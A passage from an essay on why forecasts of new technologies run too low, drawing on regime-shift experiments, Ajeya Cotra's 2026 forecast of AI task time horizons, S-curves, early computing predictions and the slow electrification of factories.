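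None of this explains why the solar projections were wrong. Costs were falling, so a modeller who made the classic mistake of extrapolating in a straight line would have been too optimistic, because the line drops too fast and soon reaches zero. The solar modellers instead forecast a percentage decline each year, and the percentage they chose was far too small.

### Deciding whether the old trend has ended

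Choosing a rate is hardest when the rate may have changed. Cade Massey and George Wu mention two companies that misjudged whether a fundamental change was under way. In the late 1980s, Xerox saw Japanese semiconductor makers moving to an X-ray manufacturing method and shifted resources into the method, expecting a fundamental change that never came. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad. It lost its dominance of the American market and eventually went bankrupt.

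Anecdotes like these can support any theory, so Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested people on a task with a correct answer. Forty people at the University of Chicago played 18 rounds on a computer. In each round, the computer drew ten balls, starting from an urn that held mostly red ones. Before any draw, it could switch to a mostly blue urn for the rest of the round. After each ball, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened, and they earned more for accurate answers. They knew the chance of a switch before each draw (2%, 5%, 10% or 20%) and the percentage of red balls in the two urns (60 and 40, 75 and 25, or 90 and 10), which made twelve conditions.

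If the first ball is blue, the probability that the computer has switched depends on the mix of balls in the urns and the chance of a switch. It is 69% if the urns are 90/10 and the chance of a switch is 20%, but 3% if the urns are 60/40 and the chance is 2%.

Participants adjusted for the system, but much too little. Massey and Wu call this system neglect, which means reacting to the latest signal while giving too little weight to how reliable signals are and how often the system changes. In the model that fitted the answers best, people treated a 2% chance of a switch as about 3.4%, and a 20% chance as about 10%. When a ball should have led them to multiply the odds by 9, they multiplied them by about 5.5, and when it should have led them to multiply the odds by 1.5, they doubled them.

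Underreaction is therefore most common where signals are precise and change is frequent, and overreaction where signals are noisy and change is rare. This pattern only compares conditions with one another, though, and the results lean towards underreaction overall. In the first experiment, people underreacted to blue balls in eleven of the twelve conditions and overreacted in one. Practice reduced the errors only in the first few rounds, and *Learning to detect change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013) found that experience helped on average but did almost nothing in some conditions.

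### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

The researcher Ajeya Cotra has provided an unusually detailed record of how a careful forecaster ends up forecasting too low. On 14 January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast how well AI models would program at the end of the year. The forecast was of their time horizon, the length of task they can complete 50% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and where Cotra now works, had put the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, at about five hours. Cotra's median forecast for December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

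By 5 March Cotra thought this much too conservative, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* goes back over the reasoning. Past growth in the time horizon supports at least three extrapolations, depending on the years used. Extrapolating from the longest record gives 5 × 2^(365 ÷ 212), or about 16.

| Years used | Doubling time | Implied time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
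| From 2024 | 118 days | about 43 hours |
| 2025 alone | about 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

Cotra had not worked out the last two figures in January. Cotra based the forecast on a remembered rule of thumb, two doublings a year, which turns five hours into 20, and added a little because recent growth might have been faster. The pace of 2025 "wasn't salient to me" compared with the rule, Cotra writes. Cotra also made the smaller mistake of counting from January instead of 24 November, when Opus 4.5 came out.

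Cotra compounded correctly but used an out-of-date rate, so this wasn't exponential growth bias. A shorter memory would have helped here, as Cotra now thinks it would have been wiser to extrapolate from the previous year alone than from the previous seven. The dispute about rates is also easier to grasp in terms of time, the wording that worked best with the Swiss students. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, or about 21 months at the slowest rate and a little under a year at the middle one.

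Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, changed Cotra's mind. In February, METR estimated its time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then corrected a bug and revised the estimate to about 12. That was half of the forecast for December, with ten months to go. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

The 12-hour estimate is uncertain. METR's task set had only 19 tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours, and people had been timed on just five of them. The model solved 14 of the 19 at least once, which left so few it couldn't do that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The slow trend, extended from Opus 4.5's score, would have predicted about 7 hours for a model released that February, the middle one about 8 and the fast one about 9. All three lie well inside the interval,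 so the measurement alone can't show which trend was right. Cotra also used other evidence, such as AI agents writing a web browser or a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

This arguably resembles Massey and Wu's condition of precise signals and frequent change, in which people underreact. The doubling time seems to have shortened more than once, and new models have repeatedly surprised close observers in the same direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both significantly exceeded one forecaster's expectations, and that Opus 4.6 then exceeded the raised expectations too.

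On the other side, the three doubling times come from overlapping years, so they may reflect a single speed-up. An estimate that could mean 5 hours or 66 is also more like a ball from the 60/40 urns, and there the greater danger is reading too much into one draw. The participants in Chicago at least knew the odds of a switch. Nobody knows them for AI, and people who disagree about how to react to a new model are often disagreeing about those odds. (A forecaster doesn't have to declare the old trend dead, and can give each growth rate a probability and revise it as results arrive.)

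Cotra's forecasts have missed in both directions too. Nearly all the benchmark scores Cotra predicted in December 2024 for the end of 2025 were too high. The forecast of AI companies' revenue was much too low, at about $17 billion against an actual $30.5 billion, though an understated starting figure may explain part of the gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's older and more famous forecast for human-level AI, which centred on the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. Testing whether forecasters in general lean low requires scored forecasts from many people, not just one.

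### Curves that flatten

People who underestimate exponential growth in experiments may be applying a habit that is sensible elsewhere. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, concede that most processes studied as exponential growth eventually reach some limit, and that another kind of curve may describe them better in the long run. If the epidemic in the Swiss experiment had kept doubling every three days, it would have reached 16 billion cases on day 72, about twice the world's population. Researchers fix the growth rate in an experiment, so a low answer is wrong. Outside the laboratory the rate can change, and a person who has watched many booms fade has some reason to lower a forecast.

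The usual alternative is an S-curve, which starts like an exponential, bends in the middle and levels off at a ceiling. In the simplest version the growth rate shrinks as the ceiling gets nearer:

growth rate = early growth rate × (1 − value ÷ ceiling)

At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than at the start, and at half the ceiling it is half as fast. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and at first double every year.

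| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 128 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,014 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 24,681 | 970 |

In year 5 a forecaster would need data accurate to about 3% to notice the lower ceiling, and even perfect data could hardly separate the other two columns. Ten years later the highest column is more than thirty times the lowest. The early part of the curve can't show where the bend is because the ceiling has barely begun to affect it. *Microbial Primer* adds that small uncertainties in early data grow along with the epidemic, so the forecast is uncertain even without considering a ceiling. In Cotra's case, forecasts based on doubling times of 212 and 118 days differ by a factor of 2.6 after one year and nearly 7 after two.

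Information about the ceiling therefore has to come from somewhere else. An epidemic's ceiling is the number of people left to infect, and the pool's is its volume. Technologies seldom have such a clear ceiling. A test scored out of 100 has one, but it is a limit of the test, and a model that scores 99 may still be improving quickly at the work the test was supposed to represent. METR has the same problem because it is short of long tasks.

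Trends can also accelerate. Cotra points out that one person has to do a one-hour programming job mostly in one go, whereas a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects by handing parts to copies of itself, and its time horizon would grow faster than exponentially. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since people on a project still benefit from understanding all of it, and splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

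Anyone who expects a trend to flatten should be able to name what will stop it and roughly when. Solar costs could not keep falling at their 2010s pace for ever, so modellers had good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but it didn't come in the decade they were forecasting.

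## The view that the uses could not have been known

The solar modellers knew that people would use the panels to make electricity, and they had to predict how cheap the panels would get and how soon. The first builders of lasers and computers knew much less about how people would use their inventions. Nobody can extrapolate a use that nobody has thought of, so if the uses of a technology were unknowable, better arithmetic and a better memory would not have helped anyone predict them.

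Rosenberg argues for this view in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*. He thinks many uncertainties begin with the first successful innovation, when engineers know that the thing works but not what it is good for, what else it needs or whether anyone will pay for it. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had treated that moment as the end of the big uncertainties, which left imitators an easy job.

### From a working invention to its uses

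Inventions usually arrive in a primitive state, and most of their value comes from later improvement. Rosenberg cites surveys showing that around 80% of research and development spending goes to improving existing products. People who judge a technology by its first version are therefore judging something that engineers will soon replace. The committee that dismissed the aircraft gas turbine in 1940 made this mistake, as did people who saw no market for computers when a computer was a room full of vacuum tubes.

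Even an invention that works well may have no obvious use. The laser did not replace anything, so there was no existing market to measure. Within about thirty years, surgeons were using lasers to repair detached retinas, textile firms to cut cloth, and music companies to reproduce sound from compact discs. Doctors first prescribed beta blockers for two heart conditions, but by the 1990s they were prescribing them for more than twenty conditions, including alcoholism.

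An invention may also depend on a second invention that is not ready yet. The physicist Charles Townes, who won a Nobel Prize for his research on the laser, recalled that Bell Labs' patent department at first refused to patent it because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". The lawyers were right about the past, but to see what the laser could do for a telephone company, they would have had to imagine sending its light down glass fibres, which in the early 1960s were good enough for looking inside a patient but not for carrying calls. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first fibre-optic one, laid in 1988, carried 40,000, and the cables of the early 1990s could carry nearly 1.5 million.

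The largest changes often come when people build a whole new system around an invention, and Rosenberg thinks new systems are extremely hard to imagine. People tend to see the invention as an accessory to the system they already have. In the 1830s and 1840s they expected railways to feed the existing canals in places too hilly or dry for new ones. Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Guglielmo Marconi, the inventor of radio, expected his customers to be steamship companies, newspapers and navies sending private messages where no wire could go. In 1915 the chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company expected much the same of the wireless telephone. These men were right about the uses they described, such as radio for ships, but they missed the larger ones.

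Inventors also tend to work on a specific problem, and the benefits may turn up in another industry. The ENIAC's designers wanted to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Rosenberg suggests that computers later changed air travel at least as much as the aviation industry's own research did. Engineers used them to design wings, pilots used them to fly, and airlines used them to sell seats. Computers also found routes that took advantage of high-altitude winds, but only once weather satellites could locate those winds. These routes probably saved the world's airlines more than $1 billion of fuel a year.

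Finally, somebody has to recognise a need and meet it at a price people will pay. Marconi understood the physics of radio, but David Sarnoff, an immigrant with little education, saw that it could bring news and music into every household. He made that happen at RCA after the First World War.

For cases like the laser, Rosenberg prefers the word "ignorance" to "uncertainty", because nobody had even a rough idea of the odds. He adds that nobody knows how the unknowns affect one another. Suppose a technology matters only if three developments all happen, and each has an even chance. If they are unrelated, the chance of all three is one in eight. If success in the first sets off a search for the other two, as Rosenberg says inventions often do, the chance could be close to one in two. A forecaster who judged each chance correctly could still be wrong about the combined chance by a factor of nearly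 four.

Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal, though he picked anecdotes that cover many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. Some are weaker than others. The gas turbine is a poor example of an unknowable use, because everyone knew what an aircraft engine was for. Bell's patent title may show how he described his invention to the patent office rather than what he hoped it would be used for. Another anecdote is about a future leader of the broadcasting industry who could think of no regular use for broadcasting except Sunday sermons, but Rosenberg gives neither his name nor a date, so readers can't check it. The uses of broadcasting also cannot have been unknowable if Sarnoff foresaw them.

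### What the computer pioneers expected

Computing is a better test because many of the people involved left a record. Rosenberg bases his account largely on the historian Paul Ceruzzi's essay "An Unforeseen Revolution". He cites it for the claim that before 1950 most people thought a few computers would be enough for the world.

That belief made more sense at the time than it does now. Invention & Technology's *Father Of The Computer Age* explains that in the early 1940s a "computer" was a person, usually a woman, with a desk calculator and a book of tables. According to Technics History's *Interactive Computing* (2025), the first machines imitated a room full of these people. A scientist handed over the instructions for a long calculation and came back later for the answer. One could estimate how many machines a country needed by dividing the total amount of calculating that scientists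 wanted done by the speed of a machine. Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015) recounts that in 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, thought it "very possible" that one machine would be enough for the whole country.

Writers quote Howard Aiken, who designed the Mark I calculator at Harvard, more often than any other computing pioneer. In the popular version, which appears in *An Unclear View of the Future*, Aiken said in 1947 that six electronic computers could meet the needs of the entire United States. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirmed from the documents that Aiken once said one or two would suffice, but only for one special kind of use. Wikiquote's *Howard H. Aiken* gives a 1952 remark that begins "Originally one thought" and mentions half a dozen large computers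 hidden away in research laboratories, so by then Aiken seems to have been describing an opinion that people had given up. That opinion was wrong, since *Computers and Science* (2026) counts 2,200 computer installations at American research universities alone between 1950 and 1971.

In Rosenberg's strongest quotation from Aiken, from 1956, Aiken said that if the basic logic of a machine for solving differential equations turned out to suit a machine for making out department-store bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". He doubted that the same design would serve both purposes, though the remark is usually read as a failure to see that shops would use computers. According to Invention & Technology, he was also an early promoter of computers for billing and accounting at gas and electric companies. He foresaw this use but not that one design could serve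 such different purposes, which is what made the computer a general-purpose technology.

IBM's managers misjudged the market too. When the company agreed to build the Mark I, at a cost of about $200,000, it expected no product line to follow. Dr. Dobb's explains that after the war, senior managers listened to their big insurance and government customers, who asked only for better versions of the punched-card machines they already had. As a result, it says, the managers saw electronics as a risk. IBM later forecast sales of 50 for its 650 computer. According to the Computer History Museum, the machine rented for less than $4,000 a month, and IBM produced nearly 2,000 of them, about forty times the forecast.

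### The remarks attributed to Watson and Olsen

Two other quotations are much more famous than any of these, but neither is well supported. The first is "I think there is a world market for about five computers", which writers usually attribute to Thomas Watson Senior, the president of IBM, and date to 1943. Shapiro, the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, searched for its source and reports in *Our Daily Bleg* finding nothing earlier than a 1981 book of misguided predictions. Sciencebase found another version that dates the remark to 1958. IEEE (1995), the engineers' professional body, labels it "probably apocryphal", and a post on the classiccmp mailing list reports that IBM's archives deny that Watson foresaw a market for only five.

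An IBM source quoted by Shapiro traces the story to his son, Thomas Watson Junior, who told IBM's stockholders on 28 April 1953 that the company had taken a paper plan for one model, the 701, to about twenty organisations. It expected five orders and came back with 18. So the remark behind the legend was about demand beating expectations. History of Computer Communications describes how production costs had already forced IBM to double the 701's monthly rent in early 1952, and how, to the younger Watson's "total amazement", customers paid it.

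The second quotation is from Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), who supposedly told a meeting of the World Future Society in Boston in 1977 that nobody had any reason to keep a computer at home. O'Toole (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, traces it to a 1984 collection of experts' mistakes, whose compilers got it from David Ahl in a 1982 interview. Ahl had once presented DEC's managers with a plan to sell personal computers, which failed for lack of Olsen's support. Shapiro looked for a record of the remark from around 1977, including in Time, which is often credited with printing it, and found none.

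Snopes classes the story as a legend. It accepts that Olsen said something similar but argues that he meant a central computer running the whole household, from the lights to the menus. Olsen gave the same explanation, saying he had once joked that nobody who took food from the refrigerator at night would want to tell the computer. But he was speaking more than twenty years later, and he had as much reason to prefer his version as Ahl had to prefer his. With no record from the time, the remark should not count as evidence.

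Olsen did apparently make a worse prediction in print. O'Toole found a Business Week passage from about 1983, visible only as a fragment in an online search, in which Olsen said that the personal computer would "fall flat on its face in business" because office workers wanted to share files and have several people on one system. That was a sensible objection to the machines of the time. Its weakness, like that of the Bell lawyers' reasoning, was that it assumed a second technology, cheap office networks, would not improve.

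### The people who expected a revolution

Many people foresaw uses of computing, some of them early, so those uses were not unforeseeable. *Predicting the future* points to the engineer Vannevar Bush, who in 1945 proposed the Memex, a device for storing documents. Edmund Berkeley's *Giant Brains: Or Machines That Think* (1949) was the first book about electronic computers for a wide audience. Communications of the ACM's *We Have Never Been Digital* lists some of Berkeley's forecasts, including lawnmowers that steer themselves, machine translation, machines that take dictation, machines that read print, and a system in which "all the pages of all books will be available by machine". Berkeley also wondered what he would do when a robot made his skills worthless. The computers he described were obsolete within a few years, but his forecasts of uses have held up much better.

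In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist, told his colleagues that the coming changes would go "far beyond those effected by printing". No American company had yet used a computer for office work. Worthington warned that the first firm in each industry to do so would run rings around its rivals, and that few could afford to give it a five-year lead. Hundreds of companies bought computers before anyone had shown that they paid, and the results nearly always disappointed. The machines needed more staff than expected, took longer to get running and were less flexible. (Worthington, who soon became a consultant on the subject, had an interest in urgency.)

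Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho tested Ceruzzi's claim in a 2004 study of published opinion from the mid-1940s to 1964. According to a summary in the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they found a pessimistic phase in the 1940s, a wildly optimistic one in the 1950s and a realistic one from 1958. Experts failed to foresee the computer's importance only before 1950. The optimists who followed escaped embarrassment because sales soared. Published opinion may favour enthusiasts with something to sell, and it does not show what ordinary managers believed. But the study limits Rosenberg's example to a few years when hardly any computers existed.

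Later enthusiasts were less lucky. The computer industry expected every home to have at least one machine, which people would use to write, read, shop and bank. According to Fourmilab, every major company bet on this, but home sales fell after an initial burst. In 1991 the futurist Paul Saffo wrote that owners of personal computers had dreamed of "electronic cottages" but "settled for word processors and spreadsheets instead", according to Elon University. Communications of the ACM counts three peaks of enthusiasm, in the 1950s, around 1980 and in the 1990s, and at each one people predicted an imminent revolution. In most of these cases people expected too much too soon, which is hard to reconcile with a general habit of underestimating.

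The optimists were better at predicting the direction than the details. The historian Richard John notes that specialists had long predicted that computers and communications networks would merge. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, correctly predicted telephones that would sort their owners' calls, but he also wrongly predicted cuff links that would communicate with each other by satellite. He was on the board of Motorola at the time, and the company was putting billions of dollars into a satellite telephone network that collapsed within months of its launch in 1998.

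### What better judgement could have changed

A person listening to all this in 1950 could not have just believed the optimists, because there were too many of them and they disagreed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr makes this point in his published reply to Rosenberg. He argues that people of the 1950s imagined the wrong things, rather than lacking imagination. They expected space travel to be common by the 1990s and feared governments with total technological control, but few foresaw cheap communication in the hands of individuals. Mokyr compares technology to evolution, in which biologists can rule out some things, such as a 300-pound insect, but can't predict which new species will appear.

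Ignorance of this kind would make forecasts wrong, but it wouldn't by itself make them too low. They are low partly because, as Rosenberg points out, people picture the new thing doing the old thing's job, and the old job is usually small. They are also low because most innovations fail, so a low forecast is usually right. Suppose that of every hundred new products, 99 sell ten units and one sells 10,000. The median forecast for any one of them should be ten, which will be a thousand times too low for the winner. The average, which matters to someone who can invest in all of them, is about 110. Forecasters could give excellent medians and still seem to have badly underestimated every technology that later became famous.

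How much training could help probably depends on the technology. Luc Soete, an economist who also replied to Rosenberg, argued that designing the next generation of computer chips is much more predictable than finding a new drug, because chip makers follow a fairly steady engineering path while drug research proceeds by trial and error. Soete also suspected that historians remember the cases whose effects were surprising. If he is right about chips, someone who studied their costs in the 1960s could have made a good guess about how cheap computers would become, and the corrections for cautious extrapolation would have helped. But that person would have had little basis for guessing that people would use computers for shopping.

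Watching how people use a new technology is likely to be a better way to learn its future uses than guessing. Technics History describes how interactive computing, in which a person works directly with the machine instead of leaving a job and coming back for the results, grew out of an air-defence project at a laboratory affiliated with MIT in the 1950s. Nobody had set out to invent it, but the researchers found it addictive. A visitor to the laboratory could have seen people using a computer in something like the modern way decades before most homes had one.

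Rosenberg is not optimistic about improving foresight and thinks it more useful to ask which incentives and institutions would resolve the uncertainty sooner. He thinks governments should pay for a range of research and avoid committing early to one large project, as he says the United States did with nuclear power at the expense of other energy sources. He wants companies to be free to disagree and follow their hunches, and he praises markets because they also end failing projects quickly. According to Stanford University News Service's *Humans not great at assessing new technology, economist says*, he gave the same uncertainty as one reason venture capitalists spread their money around. His evidence is a list of government projects that went badly, such as synthetic fuels and the artificial heart. He doesn't compare them with diversified programmes, so his advice is plausible but unproven.

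IBM's trip to show customers its paper plan for the 701 is a small example of the kind of test he has in mind. When IBM asked customers what they wanted, they asked for better punched-card machines. When it showed about twenty of them a plan for a specific computer, it learned within weeks or months that its estimate of demand was less than a third of the real figure. The test needed no forecasting skill and cost little more than the travel.

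The consequences of a bad forecast also depend on how quickly an organisation can recover. IBM's forecast for the 650 was wrong by a factor of forty, but IBM had designed the machine and could build more. According to the IT History Society, it came to lead the mainframe market without having invented the mainframe. Olsen's mistake about personal computers in business harmed DEC far more. In 1983 his strategy still relied on the minicomputer, a smaller shared machine, and DEC never caught up in personal computers.

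## The view that the effects really did arrive late

IBM and DEC misjudged how many people would want computers, but companies that bought early ones often found them disappointing. A visitor who reported that little had changed in those companies' offices would have been right. On this view, so were many other people who seem to have underestimated the technologies of their time. The diffusion lag, the time between a working invention and its measurable effect on the economy, can last decades for the largest technologies.

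Electrification is the usual example. Engineers argued about it in print for thirty years, and figures for electric motors in American factories go back to 1889, so we can compare what people said with what was happening.

### Electric light in 1879

Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records that in the spring of 1879 the House of Commons appointed a committee to consider whether town councils should adopt electric lighting and whether gas companies should supply it. Interest was already strong. According to Hansard, an MP, Mr Raikes, told the House in July that public bodies had introduced 35 bills that session seeking powers to use the electric light.

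Expert opinion was also changing quickly. On 27 May Joshua Franklin Bailey, who was arranging contracts with Thomas Edison, wrote to him that people who had thought it "ridiculous" six months earlier to replace gas with electricity now considered it quite probable. Bailey had a commercial reason to send good news, and others disagreed. The Commons ordered the printing of the committee's *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity* on 13 June, and in the same month the Popular Science Review published an article called "The Collapse of the Electric Light". JF Ptak Science Books (2008) considers such pessimism partly correct, because Edison did not have a long-lasting lamp until later that year. Even after he had one, the British trade magazine The Engineer was unconvinced. Its retrospective *January 1880* describes the "finely-honed scorn" of the magazine's original article.

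The physicist Sir William Thomson, one of two committee witnesses who made longer-range judgements, calculated that a copper wire half an inch thick could carry 21,000 horsepower for 300 miles at 80,000 volts. Even the later *Electrical Transmission And Storage Part 2* said only that the time might come when people could handle such a voltage. Thomson was right that power could be sent over long distances, as electricity companies later did, but nobody could have built his line in 1879.

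When William Preece, the Post Office's electrician, was asked whether the public would largely adopt the telephone, he replied, "I think not", in an exchange that Futility Closet's *Hello?* (2009) reprints. He thought Americans needed the telephone more, because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys, and things of that kind". This was probably a fair description of Britain in 1879, but it was a bad forecast because he assumed that messengers would stay cheap and telephones would not change.

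### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

Electric light was practical within months of these arguments, but electric power took far longer to change factories. In *From Shafts to Wires* (1983), the energy researcher Warren Devine traces the reasons through the engineers and factory owners of the time. He starts with the factory of the 1880s, where one steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. More belts ran between floors through holes that could spread a fire. The shafts and belts all turned from morning until night, however few machines were in use, and if the engine broke down the whole factory could stop.

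The first factory owners to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and left the shafts and belts in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, which a Columbia University professor visited in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms.

The next step was to divide the machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft. The engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended this in 1891, and General Electric, which made motors, was probably the first to do it on a large scale, with 43 motors at its works in Schenectady, New York. A department could now run at night without turning every shaft in the building. Factories typically saved 20 to 25% of their coal this way. But fuel usually made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%, and anyone who thought of electricity as a cheaper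 way to turn shafts had good reason to be unimpressed.

The large gains came when owners put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. Workers could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done, and overhead cranes could move through the space the belts had filled. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, add that factories no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up the shafting. Owners could build light, single-storey factories in which materials moved steadily from one machine to the next, and could change one department without shutting down the rest.

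People inside the industry understood this early. In a 1901 survey, the Columbia professor F. B. Crocker reported that factories often raised output by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. S. M. Vauclain, superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, said he would have installed electric drives "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts. An engineer at a motor company recalled promising customers 20 to 60% off their coal bills, but the customers then found "other savings than those that had been promised". The customers had bought motors to do the steam engine's job, much as people first bought computers to do the work of punched-card machines.

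Devine's figures show how long the rest of American manufacturing took to follow.

| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour rose by 12% between 1909 and 1919 and by 72% over the next ten years. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, then rose by half in one decade.

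In an article of about 1895, reproduced in insulators.info's *Niagara Falls power line*, a writer complained that the extent of the change to electric motors was "not generally realized". The writer estimated that New York had 8,000 horsepower of motors and Brooklyn about 4,000. American factories had 5.8 million horsepower of all kinds in 1889 and 9.9 million in 1899. The writer may well have been right that people had not noticed the motors, but the two cities' total was at most a fifth of 1% of the horsepower in American factories.

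The American writer Henry Adams did not underestimate electricity. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, which he printed privately in 1907, he recalled standing before the electric generators at the Paris exposition of 1900 and beginning to feel them "as a moral force". He wrote this several years later, so it isn't a forecast. Adams was looking at exhibits, though, and ordinary American factories in 1900 still used steam engines and belts. Census figures suggest that only about 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907. In *Electrifying America* (1990), the historian David Nye describes how people encountered it in lit streets, trolley cars and amusement parks.

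### Why owners kept the old plant

Most factory owners had already paid for a working steam engine and its shafts. Suppose an old steam factory makes an article for $90 in wages, coal and materials. A new electric factory could make it for $75, but the building and machines would add $20 per article, for a total of $95, so the owner should keep the old factory. Somebody starting from nothing should choose electricity, because a new steam factory would also cost $20 per article to build and $90 to run, for a total of $110. Under these conditions the better technology spreads only as fast as old factories wear out or the industry expands.

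David and Wright give this as the main reason electrification was slow before the 1920s, and Devine found that electricity companies had most success with firms building new premises. There were obstacles besides cost. Each separate motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of a single motor driving the group. Toolmakers had also designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan called for "a complete re-design" of machine tools. A textbook published in 1928 still described built-in motors as a trend.

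Owners also needed cheap electricity. In 1909 factories bought the power for 36% of their motor capacity and generated the rest. By 1919 they bought it for 57%, after large regional power stations had brought prices down. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), which compares individual factories in North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, finds large gains for manufacturers that electrified. It also points to infrastructure, along with finance, to explain why many others did not. The Detroit Edison Company tackled both problems in 1905, when it began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free.

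Engineers who understood the benefits still expected the change too soon. In 1904 G. S. Dunn felt "perfectly confident" that even very small machines would soon have their own motors. As late as 1926 an engineer at General Electric wrote that it was often difficult to say whether separate or shared motors were better. In 1962 a Maine shoe factory was still using a motor to turn its old shafts. Paul David calls this error "technological presbyopia", after the long-sightedness that comes with age, because enthusiasts see the distant future clearly and the obstacles in front of them poorly. He adds that when their predictions don't come true on time, other people dismiss the technology as hype.

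### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity is the output an industry gets from a given combination of labour and capital. Economists use it to distinguish growth due to better methods from growth due to more machinery or hours of work. In American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, and by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. At that rate, the same workers and machines would produce about two thirds more after ten years.

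The improvement was unusually widespread. In 13 of the 14 main industry groups, total factor productivity, counting purchased energy, grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David and Wright take this as a sign of a common cause, since unrelated inventions would have helped only some industries. They also found that capital productivity rose most in the industries that electrified most.

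The labour market changed too. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and Congress restricted it afterwards. Industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers who had relied on cheap labour now had a strong reason to reorganise the work, hire more carefully and keep people longer. David and Wright think the surge came from this change and electrification together, and that neither alone would have made the 1920s so exceptional.

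Britain and Japan provide a rough check. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6% a year before the First World War to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, when the country built its national grid. In Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s, then fell back to 2.2%. That growth rose at about the same time in three different economies supports the case for electricity, but the size of the rise varied too much for electricity alone to have determined it.

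### Computers and the productivity statistics

In a book review in July 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The data supported him. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) uses an estimate that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, but by 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

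David had proposed the electric motor as an explanation in his 1990 paper "The Dynamo and the Computer". In History News Network's summary, an observer in 1900 would have found "little evidence" that electricity was making business more efficient, although generating stations had been running in New York and London since 1881. David estimated that computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the twentieth century.

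Part of his argument is arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of making something by 30%, and its share of production follows an S-curve, growing at first by 20% a year. The gain for the whole economy in a given year is roughly:

productivity growth = saving × yearly rise in share ÷ (1 − saving × share)

| Share of production using the new method | Growth in that share per year | Growth in overall productivity per year |
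|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 15% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 75% | 5% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 1% | 0.4% |

The method spreads fastest, in percentage terms, when it has the least effect on the total, and its effect on productivity peaks after more than half of production has switched. In the first row, someone watching sales would see a boom, while a government statistician would see almost no change in productivity.

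The real delay was longer than this. Electric motors went from 25% to 53% of factory power between 1909 and 1919, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 0.2% a year. David found that the gains came with motors that drove individual machines, which most factories did not yet have. David and Wright also suspect that the war held back investment. A count of adopters would have overstated how much had changed, because it would have included owners who had only attached a motor to their old shafts.

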